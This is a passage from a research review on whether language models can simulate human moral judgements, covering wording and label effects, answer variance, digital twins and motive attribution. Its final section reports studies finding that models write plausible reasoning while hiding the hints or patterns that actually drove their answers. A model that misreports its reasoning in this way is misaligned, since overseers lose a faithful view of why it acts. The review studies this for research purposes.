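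Their results are still good evidence against the simplest form of memorisation, since a model cannot have stored ratings for scenarios that did not exist when it was trained. But they don't show that a model's ratings will change when one decisive word does, and many experiments in moral psychology depend on such a word. Two groups of participants read the same story, except that the agent "knew" about the danger in one version and "did not know" in the other. A researcher who wants to use a model for that kind of study should give the marathon runner example much more weight than the correlation of .95.

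Newer models may help identify confusing items. Dillion and colleagues asked three models to predict how confusing people would find each scenario. The correlation with people's ratings was .31 for GPT-3.5, .46 for GPT-4o-mini and .81 for GPT-5. A model could therefore flag a sentence like the one about the kitten before researchers pay participants to read it.

### Saying "no" to both questions

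Models should handle changes in wording more easily when the meaning stays the same. Suppose someone asks a model whether she should report a friend for shoplifting, or asks instead whether she should keep quiet. A model with a settled view will say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, because "no" to the first means keeping quiet and "no" to the second means reporting her friend.

Many models' agreement with people doesn't reliably survive a change of wording. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in four studies. They asked models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 to give advice on realistic dilemmas and to answer as a research participant would. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Where self-interest conflicted with the common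 good, the models were more altruistic than people. Where breaking a moral rule would bring about a better outcome, they usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more strongly than people. This is another case of models exaggerating a human tendency, in this case omission bias, which is a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action.

The second study, with 474 participants, found the same preference for inaction. It also found that the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no". Most of the models would reverse their advice if the question was phrased the other way round.

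A researcher who asks only one form of the question cannot tell these two biases apart. Let a be the share of answers in favour of acting when "yes" means acting, and b the share when "no" means acting. Then

lean towards acting = (a + b)/2 − 1/2

lean towards "no" = (b − a)/2

If a model favours reporting the friend in 10% of its answers to the first question and 50% of its answers to the second, its average is 30%, which is 20 percentage points below an even split. That is its real lean against reporting. It also leans towards answering "no" by 20 points. The first question alone combines the two effects, so the model would seem to lean against reporting by 40 points. If a model answers "no" to every question, its answers are no evidence about human opinion.

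Cheung and colleagues found both biases in the models again in their third study, which used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts instead of artificial dilemmas. They also gave these conflicts to 491 people, who, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, did not show the biases.

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without post-training and concluded that both biases probably come from post-training. This is plausible, because developers discourage harmful advice and a chatbot that tells someone not to do something will seldom look harmful. But post-training does not always have this effect. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o, a post-trained chatbot, as an exception to the "no" bias. And in the trolley comparison, ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet both chose to flip the switch, although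 they could have chosen to do nothing.

### Changing the labels

The self-driving-car dilemmas have labelled, ordered options instead of "yes" and "no". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated part of Takemoto's experiment. With his prompt, their results for the smaller Llama 2 model were virtually identical to his. They then changed only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Nearly all of the model's preferences reversed, and it chose "(B)" almost every time it gave a valid answer.

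A model that always chooses the same label should show no preferences, because the characters it spares should vary at random. Oh and Demberg traced the apparent preferences to the program that generated the scenarios, which did not distribute the characters evenly between the two options. In dilemmas about the number of characters, for instance, the larger group was on the same side about 75% of the time. A model that always gave one label would therefore spare one group in about 75% of these dilemmas and the other in about 25%, an AMCE of about 0.5 in size. The AMCEs for species, age, sex, fitness and social status would be within a few hundredths of that size. In dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians, each group was always on the same side, so the same model would have an AMCE of 1 or -1, the largest possible size.

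This affects some of the Moral Machine findings more than others. GPT-4's scores of over 0.9 for sparing humans and larger groups are too high to come from label bias, even if the scenarios had the same imbalance. A preference of 0.4 for women over men could in principle come from label bias alone. Oh and Demberg retested seven models with balanced scenarios. The larger models, including GPT-4, still had consistent preferences on several features, but many differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported.

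Four open models then answered the balanced dilemmas in 16 formats. The formats varied the labels, the order, the punctuation, and the instruction, which was sometimes phrased as a question ("Can you respond with one word only?"). The largest model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, changed its answer in 16% of cases on average when the labels stayed "Case 1" and "Case 2", and in 25% when they were "(A)" and "(B)". It gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. That figure was 1.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and almost zero for the two smaller models.

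The 12.6% figure understates the model's consistency, because a single change in 16 answers counts as a failure. A model that answered at random would be consistent in only about 0.003% of cases. At least one of the formats also changed the meaning, by asking which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving". Another listed "Case 2" before "Case 1", an order that may never have appeared in the model's training data. Oh and Demberg also sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.6, so a model that gave two options nearly equal probability would sometimes change its answer even if the prompt stayed the same.

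For dilemmas in which the two groups differed in just one of the six main features, Oh and Demberg compared the answers to three prompts: the original, a variant with "Case" labels and the same variant with letters. Three random guesses would include a mismatch 75% of the time. Llama 3.1's answers included a mismatch in 16% of dilemmas between humans and pets, 22% of those between more and fewer characters, 45% for social status, 59% for age and for fitness, and 70% for sex, which is close to the rate for random guesses.

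So the preferences that best survive rewording are the ones that most models share with people. Where a model's preference is weak, the label or the order may decide the answer. Oh and Demberg conclude, more harshly, that the models cannot reason about such dilemmas. They support this with a control in which one option killed the characters and the other spared everyone. Llama 3.1 chose correctly in 99% of these cases with the "Case" labels and 94% with letters, which shows that it could follow the task. But the control cannot distinguish a model that is unable to weigh values from one that has no firm preference about which of two strangers should die. Oh and Demberg also did not give the relabelled dilemmas to people, some of whom might have changed their answers too, particularly when choosing between men and women.

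Larger models did better in this study, and Dillion and colleagues cite other tests in which the largest and newest models were less sensitive to formatting than smaller ones, though formatting still affected them. Oh and Demberg tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

The usual remedy from research with people also works for models. If every dilemma appears in both orders and with several sets of labels, a constant preference for one position or label cancels out in the average, just as the lean towards "no" does when a researcher asks both forms of a question. Researchers may be reluctant to do this because changing the format makes the comparison with people less direct. For this reason, the main analysis in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* kept the exact wording and options that the human participants had seen. Since model answers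 are easy to collect, a researcher can meet both aims by using the original format first and then a dozen others. If the verdict changes between formats, the match or mismatch in the original one was partly an accident of presentation.

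## Do models capture how people differ?

If a researcher asks directly, models can estimate reasonably well what share of a population will choose each option. Predicting a group's answers is harder because a model must also estimate how those shares vary with country, religion or politics. Models usually get the direction of a group difference right but tend to exaggerate its size. Predicting one person's answer is even harder, because people who share all those traits still disagree, and models do it poorly unless they receive a great deal of information about that person.

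### One model, 500 answers

When a researcher asks a model 500 times to rate an act, all the ratings come from the same probabilities, which need not match the shares of people who would choose each rating. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) compares treating these ratings as 500 respondents to questioning one participant repeatedly. The ratings will vary little if the model gives one of them a very high probability, which can happen even when people disagree about the act.

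In an early test, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to some questions almost every time. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, took 14 studies that a large replication project had run on people and gave each one to the model about 1,000 times. In six of them, including a trolley problem, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, so the planned analysis was impossible. In a study comparing the moral values of liberals and conservatives, GPT-3.5 described itself as strongly conservative in 1,026 of 1,030 runs and as moderate in the other four, which left no liberals to compare. In another study, it chose a kiss from a favourite film star over 50 dollars in all 1,040 runs, whether the prize was certain or only 1% likely. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model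 responded to matters of taste and moral judgement as if they had a right answer.

Abdurahman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a moral questionnaire 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of people from 19 populations. The questionnaire was from 2023, and the model was unlikely to have seen it in training. Depending on the moral domain, the variance of the model's answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than that of people's answers, which means the standard deviation was roughly seven to eleven times smaller.

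Newer models still do not accurately capture how people's moral judgements differ. When Dillion and colleagues had four models each rate their 144 moral scenarios 500 times, GPT-5's ratings were only slightly closer to the human distribution than GPT-3.5's.

### Asking for the spread

Dillion and colleagues argue that the problem comes partly from how the model is asked. A researcher can ask it to describe how people's ratings would be distributed, instead of asking for one rating after another. They tried several methods. In one, the model states the proportion of people it expects at each of the nine points from -4 to 4. In another, it estimates only the mean and standard deviation, and the researchers draw answers from a bell curve with those values, cut off at the ends of the scale. A longer version also asks about the distribution's shape, such as whether it has two peaks. The last method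 averages the stated proportions with the bell curve.

One way to score the results is the total variation distance. If pᵢ is the share of people who choose option i and qᵢ is the share the model predicts, then

distance = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people choose the five points of a scale, and a model always chooses the middle one. The gaps are 10, 20, 60, 20 and 10 percentage points, which add up to 120. Half of that is 60, so the distance is 0.6, meaning that 60% of the model's answers would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap.

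The table shows the average distances for the moral scenarios.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Stated proportions | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Mean, standard deviation and shape | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Blend | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

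Repeated sampling was the worst method for every model, but the best method varied. GPT-5 did equally well with stated proportions and the blend, and GPT-4o-mini did best with the blend. GPT-3.5 and Qwen did best when asked for only the mean and standard deviation. Qwen produced nine usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Questions about the distribution's shape made the results worse for every model, so asking for more detail does not necessarily help.

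The comparison is slightly unfair to repeated sampling, because there the model had to rate the act itself, while with the other methods it had to answer about human participants. But this can't explain much of the gap, because repeated sampling also came last on the survey on family and gender roles, where the model had to answer as one randomly selected participant. GPT-4.1's distance over the pooled countries was 0.52 with repeated sampling and 0.13 with stated proportions, and Llama 3.3's was 0.55 and 0.24.

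Part of the improvement comes from spreading the answers out. In the five-point example, someone who knew nothing about the question could assign 20% to every option and have a distance of only 0.2. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict how people disagree about a particular act. A more informative test is whether the model can distinguish divisive acts from uncontroversial ones. The correlation between the estimated and actual standard deviations was .32 for GPT-3.5, .35 for GPT-4o-mini and .53 for GPT-5, which indicates a moderate ability to do so.

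Stated proportions also describe one question at a time, so they do not show whether the people who condemn tax evasion also condemn adultery. Much of moral psychology is about such connections. To study them, a researcher needs simulated people who each answer many questions.

### Countries and identity groups

Dillion and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the average answer to each of the 36 family questions in each of the 32 countries. GPT-4.1's estimates correlated with the real averages at .60, and Llama's at .50.

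A model could achieve part of that correlation without capturing any differences between countries. Some statements about family life get more agreement than others nearly everywhere, and the correlation pools almost every combination of question and country. A model that gave the same 36 estimates for Japan as for Denmark would still have a positive correlation. To test whether a model captures how countries differ, a researcher would have to compare countries within each question.

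Accuracy also varied between countries, and the pattern differed between the two models. GPT-4.1 was most accurate in the United States, Italy, Hungary, Sweden and Germany (squared errors of 0.25 to 0.31) and least accurate in Denmark, Taiwan, France, Greece and Japan (0.59 to 0.84). Llama was most accurate in India, South Africa, the United States, Switzerland and Italy, and least accurate in the Philippines, France, Finland, Slovenia and Japan.

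These lists do not show models representing Western countries well and the rest of the world badly, but other studies find something close to that pattern. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared models with large cross-cultural datasets. On cognitive tasks, the models performed most like people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and the resemblance fell with cultural distance from those societies (r = -.70). Asking questions in other languages does not seem to remove this closer match to Western people. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) collected a model's moral and civic judgements in several languages and compared them with two large values surveys. The answers varied with the language but still fitted Western countries best.

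The two sets of results may be compatible, because Dillion and colleagues named the country in each prompt and asked the model to estimate its average. A model whose own answers lean towards American views might still estimate Indian views well when asked about India. If so, the lean will cause the most error in studies where researchers don't tell the model whose answers they want, then treat the results as human psychology in general.

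Naming a group can also lead a model to misrepresent it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that models used in place of participants can misportray identity groups and flatten them, making their members seem more alike than they are. Abdurahman and colleagues cite their work for the claim that the problem comes from how the models are trained.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 Americans, and a later version of the paper repeated the work with the 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5. When the model received only basic facts about each person, such as age, gender, race and political ideology, it flattened the differences between people. The standard deviation of its survey answers was only 70% of that among the real participants. It also overstated how closely people's attitudes follow their ideology, with an average correlation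 of .57, compared with .26 among the real participants. Real conservatives hold many views that are not especially conservative, and the simulation missed much of this.

The direction of group differences is easier to predict. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested two recent models on opinion surveys, with a few examples in the prompt. It reports that Claude Opus 5 got the direction right 82.9% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 80.9%, under a rule that gave half credit to an answer that did not move. A statistical model based on demographics scored 76.8%. A researcher can get a useful first guess from a current model about which of two groups is more likely to approve of something, but should be wary of its estimate of how far apart they are.

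### From groups to individuals

Good predictions about individuals can still give a wrong picture of the population. Suppose 60% of a group support a law, and a model has no information that distinguishes supporters from opponents. Its most accurate prediction for each member is "support", which is right 60% of the time but makes the group look unanimous. If the model instead predicts "support" for a random 60% of members and "oppose" for the rest, it gets the group's split exactly right, but its accuracy for individuals falls to 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

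In *Simulating Public Opinion*, Miranda and Balbi (2025) compared two ways of predicting American survey respondents' views on ten political topics from facts about their background and values. One was Gemma 3, a small open language model. The other was a random forest, a conventional statistical method, which they trained on other respondents' answers. The two were about equally good at predicting individuals' views, but Gemma 3 came closer to the overall distribution of views on most topics.

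Researchers use persona prompts to predict individuals' answers from a short list of traits. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and place of living of 500 real respondents per country, and had it answer the family questions as each of them. Its answers correlated with the respondents' own at only .28, and even this figure includes differences between questions and countries as well as between people. The squared error was 1.84. The published correlation and regression slope imply that guessing 2.86, the overall human average, for every person and question would have produced a smaller error.

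The personas did make the answers more varied. Their distance from the pooled human distribution was 0.37, compared with 0.55 for repeated sampling and 0.24 for stated proportions (lower is better). India and South Africa were among the countries whose averages Llama estimated best, but they were also among the five where it predicted individuals worst. This could happen if people there disagree a lot, which would make individual answers hard to predict even if the average is easy to estimate.

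### What "85% as accurate" means

Park and colleagues gave the model far more information about each person. An automated interviewer talked with each of the 1,052 participants for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The researchers then put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and told the model to answer as that person. The paper calls these simulated individuals generative agents. In the original version of the study, they gave the same answer as the real person 69% of the time on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

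The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later and matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives 0.85, so the agents were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers, although they matched only 69% of the answers. The division is reasonable, because no one should expect a model to predict answers that people change within two weeks, but it makes the results look better than they are. In a comparison from the later version of the paper, giving everyone the most common answer to each question, with no model, matched 59.3% of answers. People's own consistency was 79.5% in that analysis, so this method would be "75% as accurate" as people repeating themselves.

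A fairer scale starts at the score for always predicting the most common answer and ends at the score people get for matching their own answers when they are asked again. The last column of the table shows how much of that gap each approach closed.

| Information given to Claude Opus 5.5 | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer, no model) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
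| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

Demographic facts barely improved predictions about individuals, while the interviews closed half of the gap. That is a substantial achievement, though some of it is closer to reading answers from the transcript than to predicting them. According to Park and colleagues, the transcript contains the answer to about one question in ten and gives some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

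A model can match a person's answers more often than she matches them herself, so people's own consistency is not a true upper limit on accuracy either. Someone who answers "agree" on 80% of occasions and "disagree" on the rest will match her own earlier answer 68% of the time. A model that always predicts "agree" will match her 80% of the time, which gives it a score of 118% when divided by her own consistency. A score near 100% therefore does not show that a model has captured everything stable about a person.

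### Digital twins in new studies

A digital twin is a model that answers as a particular person, using detailed data about them. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Olivier Toubia and his colleagues released a dataset for building twins of more than 2,000 Americans, each of whom had answered over 500 questions on personality, economic preferences, reasoning and other subjects. The first twins were 72% accurate on questions the researchers had held back, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

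Peng, Gui and colleagues, including Toubia, then gave the twins a much harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from views on hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation, and compared each person's answers with their twin's. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average gap between person and twin, where the gap is measured as a share of the scale's range. The correlation in the table is calculated across people, separately for each outcome.

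| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | .00 |
| None | 0.734 | .08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | .15 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | .20 |

The model's accuracy of 75% was little better than the 73% it scored without any information about the person. The 500 answers did not significantly improve accuracy over demographics. They did help the model rank people, but the correlation was still weak, at .20. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no setting with a correlation above .23.

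Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, partly because they correlated each person's answers with the agent's across questions rather than across people. Nearly everyone considers theft worse than jumping a queue, so a model that predicts the same pair of ratings for everyone will correlate well with each person across questions, but not at all across people. Only the correlation across people is relevant to finding out who is more likely to vote for a candidate or forgive a lie.

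The twins also varied too little: their answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those the model gave without personal information (a gap of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the person it was supposed to represent (0.252), so the twins mostly gave the model's usual answers with small adjustments.

In the later version of Park and colleagues' study, the model captured individual differences better when it had more information about each person. Given only demographics, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with a model given no information about the person on 75% of questions and with the real person on 61%, as Peng and colleagues would predict. Given the person's interview and survey answers, it agreed with the no-information model on 64% and with the person on 73%. The standard deviation of its answers rose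 from 70% to 87% of that of people's answers. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology fell from .57 to .38, still well above the .26 found in people.

The newer model may explain some of the difference between the two studies, but the questions probably matter too. The General Social Survey asks about work, religion and social attitudes, all of which are likely to come up in a two-hour conversation about someone's life. Many of Peng and colleagues' outcomes were reactions to unfamiliar material, and a person's record contains few direct clues about how they would react to it.

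Park and colleagues' own data showed the same limit for behaviour. Their participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, whatever information the model had received. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The interviews made the model much better at predicting how people would describe their lives and opinions, but no better at predicting their choices in the games.

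## Does the same verdict mean the same reasoning?

Two people can agree that a doctor was right to report a colleague's fraud but disagree about whether she wanted to protect the public or ruin a rival. A survey that asked only for their verdicts would show only the agreement. Models can agree with people in the same limited way. In a 2026 study, five models ranked the characters of whistleblowers much as people did, but credited the whistleblowers with kinder motives. Asking a model to explain itself does not reliably reveal such differences, because it can write a convincing explanation that leaves out what produced its answer.

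### Why did the doctor report it?

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a scenario and human ratings from earlier research with two samples, of 125 and 742 people. In the scenario, a physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for services that nobody provided. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Each person read one version and rated 28 statements about Dr Bauer, 16 on character and 12 on motives, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The motives were duty ("wanted to do the right thing"), helping ("wanted to help others"), self-interest and hostility ("wanted to humiliate others").

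Five models then rated the same statements, 200 times for each version and sample. The prompts assigned personas with roughly the same mix of ages, genders and student status as the human samples.

People in the smaller sample rated Dr Bauer's character at 4.34 for telling the compliance department, 4.05 for telling the authorities, 3.38 for telling the newspaper and 2.70 for staying silent. Three models put the four versions in the same order, and the other two departed from it only where their own ratings were almost equal. Llama 3.1's four averages correlated with people's at .92, but it made a serious error in rating silence (4.09) about the same as going to the newspaper (4.08), which people rated 0.68 points higher than silence.

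The table shows how much the average ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud in any way instead of staying silent.

| Rating | People (smaller sample) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +0.62 | +1.12 | +2.21 | +2.27 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 | +1.74 | +4.95 | +3.62 | +3.93 |
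| Helping | -0.01 | +0.65 | +1.74 | +2.15 | +2.60 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | -0.80 | -0.31 | -1.06 | -2.76 | -0.73 | -3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | +0.26 | -0.20 | +0.49 | -0.15 | -0.38 |

People did not rate a doctor who reported the fraud as more eager to help others than one who kept quiet, but every model did, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. The human result does not depend on the smaller sample of 125 people, because the averages for the larger sample imply a difference of only about -0.1.

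The models' usual tendency to exaggerate cannot explain this gap. If a model only stretched people's ratings, a change of almost zero would remain almost zero. Wu and Dreher point out that rescaling the models' ratings to fit the human averages would leave most of the disagreement.

People suspected Dr Bauer of hostility mostly for going to the newspaper. They rated the hostility at 3.68 in that case and 1.98 for going to the compliance department, a difference of 1.70 points. The models also rated it higher for going to the newspaper, but by only 0.23 to 1.32 points.

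One possible explanation is that the models' ratings follow a general impression of good or bad, so that a doctor who does the right thing scores well on every admirable motive. The study was not designed to test this. Wu and Dreher list training text, post-training, the interpretation of the prompt and the use of the scale as possible causes, but do not choose between them.

They also examined how the motive ratings went together with the character rating, using a regression of this form:

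character = a + b₁(duty) + b₂(helping) + b₃(self-interest) + b₄(hostility) + adjustments for version and sample

For people, b₄ was between -0.13 and -0.15. Among people who read the same version and rated the other motives the same, a hostility rating one point higher predicted a character rating about 0.14 points lower. In most of the models, b₄ was between -0.07 and 0.01, so a higher hostility rating predicted little or no difference in the character rating. The difference from people was statistically significant for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was less robust for GPT-4o than for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. When Wu and Dreher repeatedly reduced the model samples to the size of the human ones, the GPT-4o result stayed significant in only 59% of the repetitions.

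These coefficients do not show how anyone reached a judgement. A person might detect hostility and therefore think less of Dr Bauer, or dislike Dr Bauer and therefore suspect hostility. Both the people and the models rated motives and character together, so the data cannot show which judgement led to the other. The models' ratings also bunched at the ends of the scale, which can distort a regression. Depending on the model, between 45% and 71% of answers gave the highest rating to all three statements about duty.

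Wu and Dreher's smaller human sample read about the fraud as a recent event in their own team, while the larger one read that they had heard about it some time later. The larger sample rated duty 0.34 points lower, but the models' ratings changed by no more than 0.07 points when given the corresponding text and personas. Wu and Dreher similarly caution that the human samples also differed in age and recruitment, so the human gap may have nothing to do with how people learned of the fraud.

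The study covers one scenario, and its analysis was not preregistered. Even so, it shows how matching verdicts could mislead a researcher. Someone who relied on these models would correctly conclude that people think better of whistleblowers than of silent colleagues, but might wrongly attribute this to whistleblowers seeming more eager to help.

### Can models pick out what matters?

A model whose reasoning differs from people's might still reason well. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares moral reasoning with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would repeat their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller. The study therefore had judges compare written answers side by side, instead of checking verdicts against a human average.

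Each answer had to show five skills: naming the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgement and identifying what further information would help. In the first experiment, six models and a group of lay people answered 12 cases from published research. The 590 judges, also lay people, chose the better answer in each pair they saw, separately for each skill.

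Kilov and colleagues turned these choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests. If βᵢ and βⱼ are the scores of two competitors, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

On a scale where lay people score 0, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for naming the relevant features, which means its answer would beat a lay person's about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any skill.

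In a published case, the writer has already picked out the relevant facts, but someone who comes across an injured person in the street has to notice that the injury matters and the day of the week does not. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite unpublished stories to remove morally loaded language. A moral philosopher then chose the best 12. These cases mixed the important facts with irrelevant details.

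The table shows how often each model would beat a lay person at naming the relevant features, calculated from the scores. "No clear difference" means the result was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
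| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

The results for weighing the features changed in a similar way. Three models did better than the lay people on the published cases, but none did on the new ones, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did significantly worse. The models and the lay people did not differ significantly on the new cases in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than the lay people at spotting missing information. So the models' weakness was mainly in finding and weighing the relevant facts, and it varied a good deal between models.

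Kilov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning. This is plausible, but their comparison cannot show how much each model's own answers worsened. A different group of lay people answered the new cases, and the scores are relative to that group, so a model's score would also have fallen if the human answers had improved. The researchers also compared the models with the best human answer to each case, chosen partly for its persuasiveness, which is a harder standard than a typical answer.

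Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and the judges did not rate their answers significantly above the lay people's on any skill. Thoughtful lay people may reason as well as philosophers about everyday conflicts, or lay judges may not recognise or value what philosophers do better. The judges' agreement with each other is little help in deciding between these explanations, because on average 73% of them sided with the majority, and random choices would have given a little over 60%.

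Researchers seldom test these skills. Snoswell and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Kilov's, surveyed 69 papers and found that all but one evaluated verdicts. Only 33 asked for justifications, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. Three tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information, and only one gave models a raw stream of information to search for moral considerations.

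In some form, 52 of the papers treated human verdicts as the correct answers. Snoswell and colleagues object to this because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. They would instead judge a model on whether its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are reasonable. A model could do well by this standard without matching the average person.

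### What readers' preferences show

Many researchers assess the quality of moral reasoning by asking readers what they think of it. In an early study of this kind, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. A university student had written one passage and GPT-4 the other. Participants rated the passages before learning that a computer had written any of them, and only seven guessed that the source was not human.

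Participants preferred GPT-4's passages on most measures, and the median participant agreed with GPT-4 in two more pairs than with the student, which would be six pairs to four for someone who always had a preference. They also rated GPT-4 as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair, but not more compassionate. The student passages were the best of those that 68 undergraduates had written, while the researchers used GPT-4's first response to each question.

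Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. About 80% of participants were right more than half the time. GPT-4's passages were therefore recognisable as well as popular, and the researchers suggest that the passages' apparent quality may have helped participants identify them. Many participants also mentioned word choice and length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' passages.

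These results are not evidence that GPT-4 thinks as people do, just as preferring a calculator's answers is not evidence that it does sums like a person. In this study, the passages did not even pass for human writing once readers knew to look for the difference.

How good an answer seems may also depend on things other than its reasoning. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published response to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the preference to style. If that is right, a weak argument in the same polished prose might have been rated nearly as highly.

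*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard by comparing GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

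That headline overstates the evidence. The comparison involved only one expert, and the raters judged how good the advice seemed, hence the word "perceived" in the paper's title. The lay judges in Kilov and colleagues' experiment did not rate philosophers above lay people, so a model can match an expert in such ratings without an expert's skill.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) is a fuller report of the GPT-3.5 study that found a preference for the model's justifications in complex dilemmas. The researchers collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. New participants then guessed the source of each answer and said whether they agreed with it. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time for the older version and 71% for the newer one.

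Readers preferred the models' answers in dilemmas where the decision-maker would have to harm someone directly, such as by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, and this preference was statistically significant only for the newer version. They may have preferred its verdicts more than its reasoning. The measure of agreement averaged readers' answers about the yes-or-no verdict and the justification. In these dilemmas, the newer version endorsed the harmful act less often than the human respondents did, and readers tended to disagree with justifications that weighed lives saved against lives lost.

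Overall, participants also agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whatever the true source. They could therefore prefer a model's answers in difficult dilemmas while tending to think that people had written the answers they liked.

### Do the written reasons explain the verdict?

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Readers cannot judge this from the text alone, because a made-up reason can be as sensible as a real one. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether a model's justifications were the real basis of its verdicts.

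A model's written reasons can influence its verdict only if they come before it, because the model computes the verdict from the preceding text. That text also includes the prompt, so the verdict may depend on details that the written reasons never mention.

To test for such hidden influences, researchers add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the addition. Miles Turpin and his colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they began the prompt with worked examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible step-by-step arguments for it without mentioning the pattern.

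In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the same approach to newer models trained to reason at length before answering. They put hints in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular option, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In those cases, the written reasoning often did not mention the hint.

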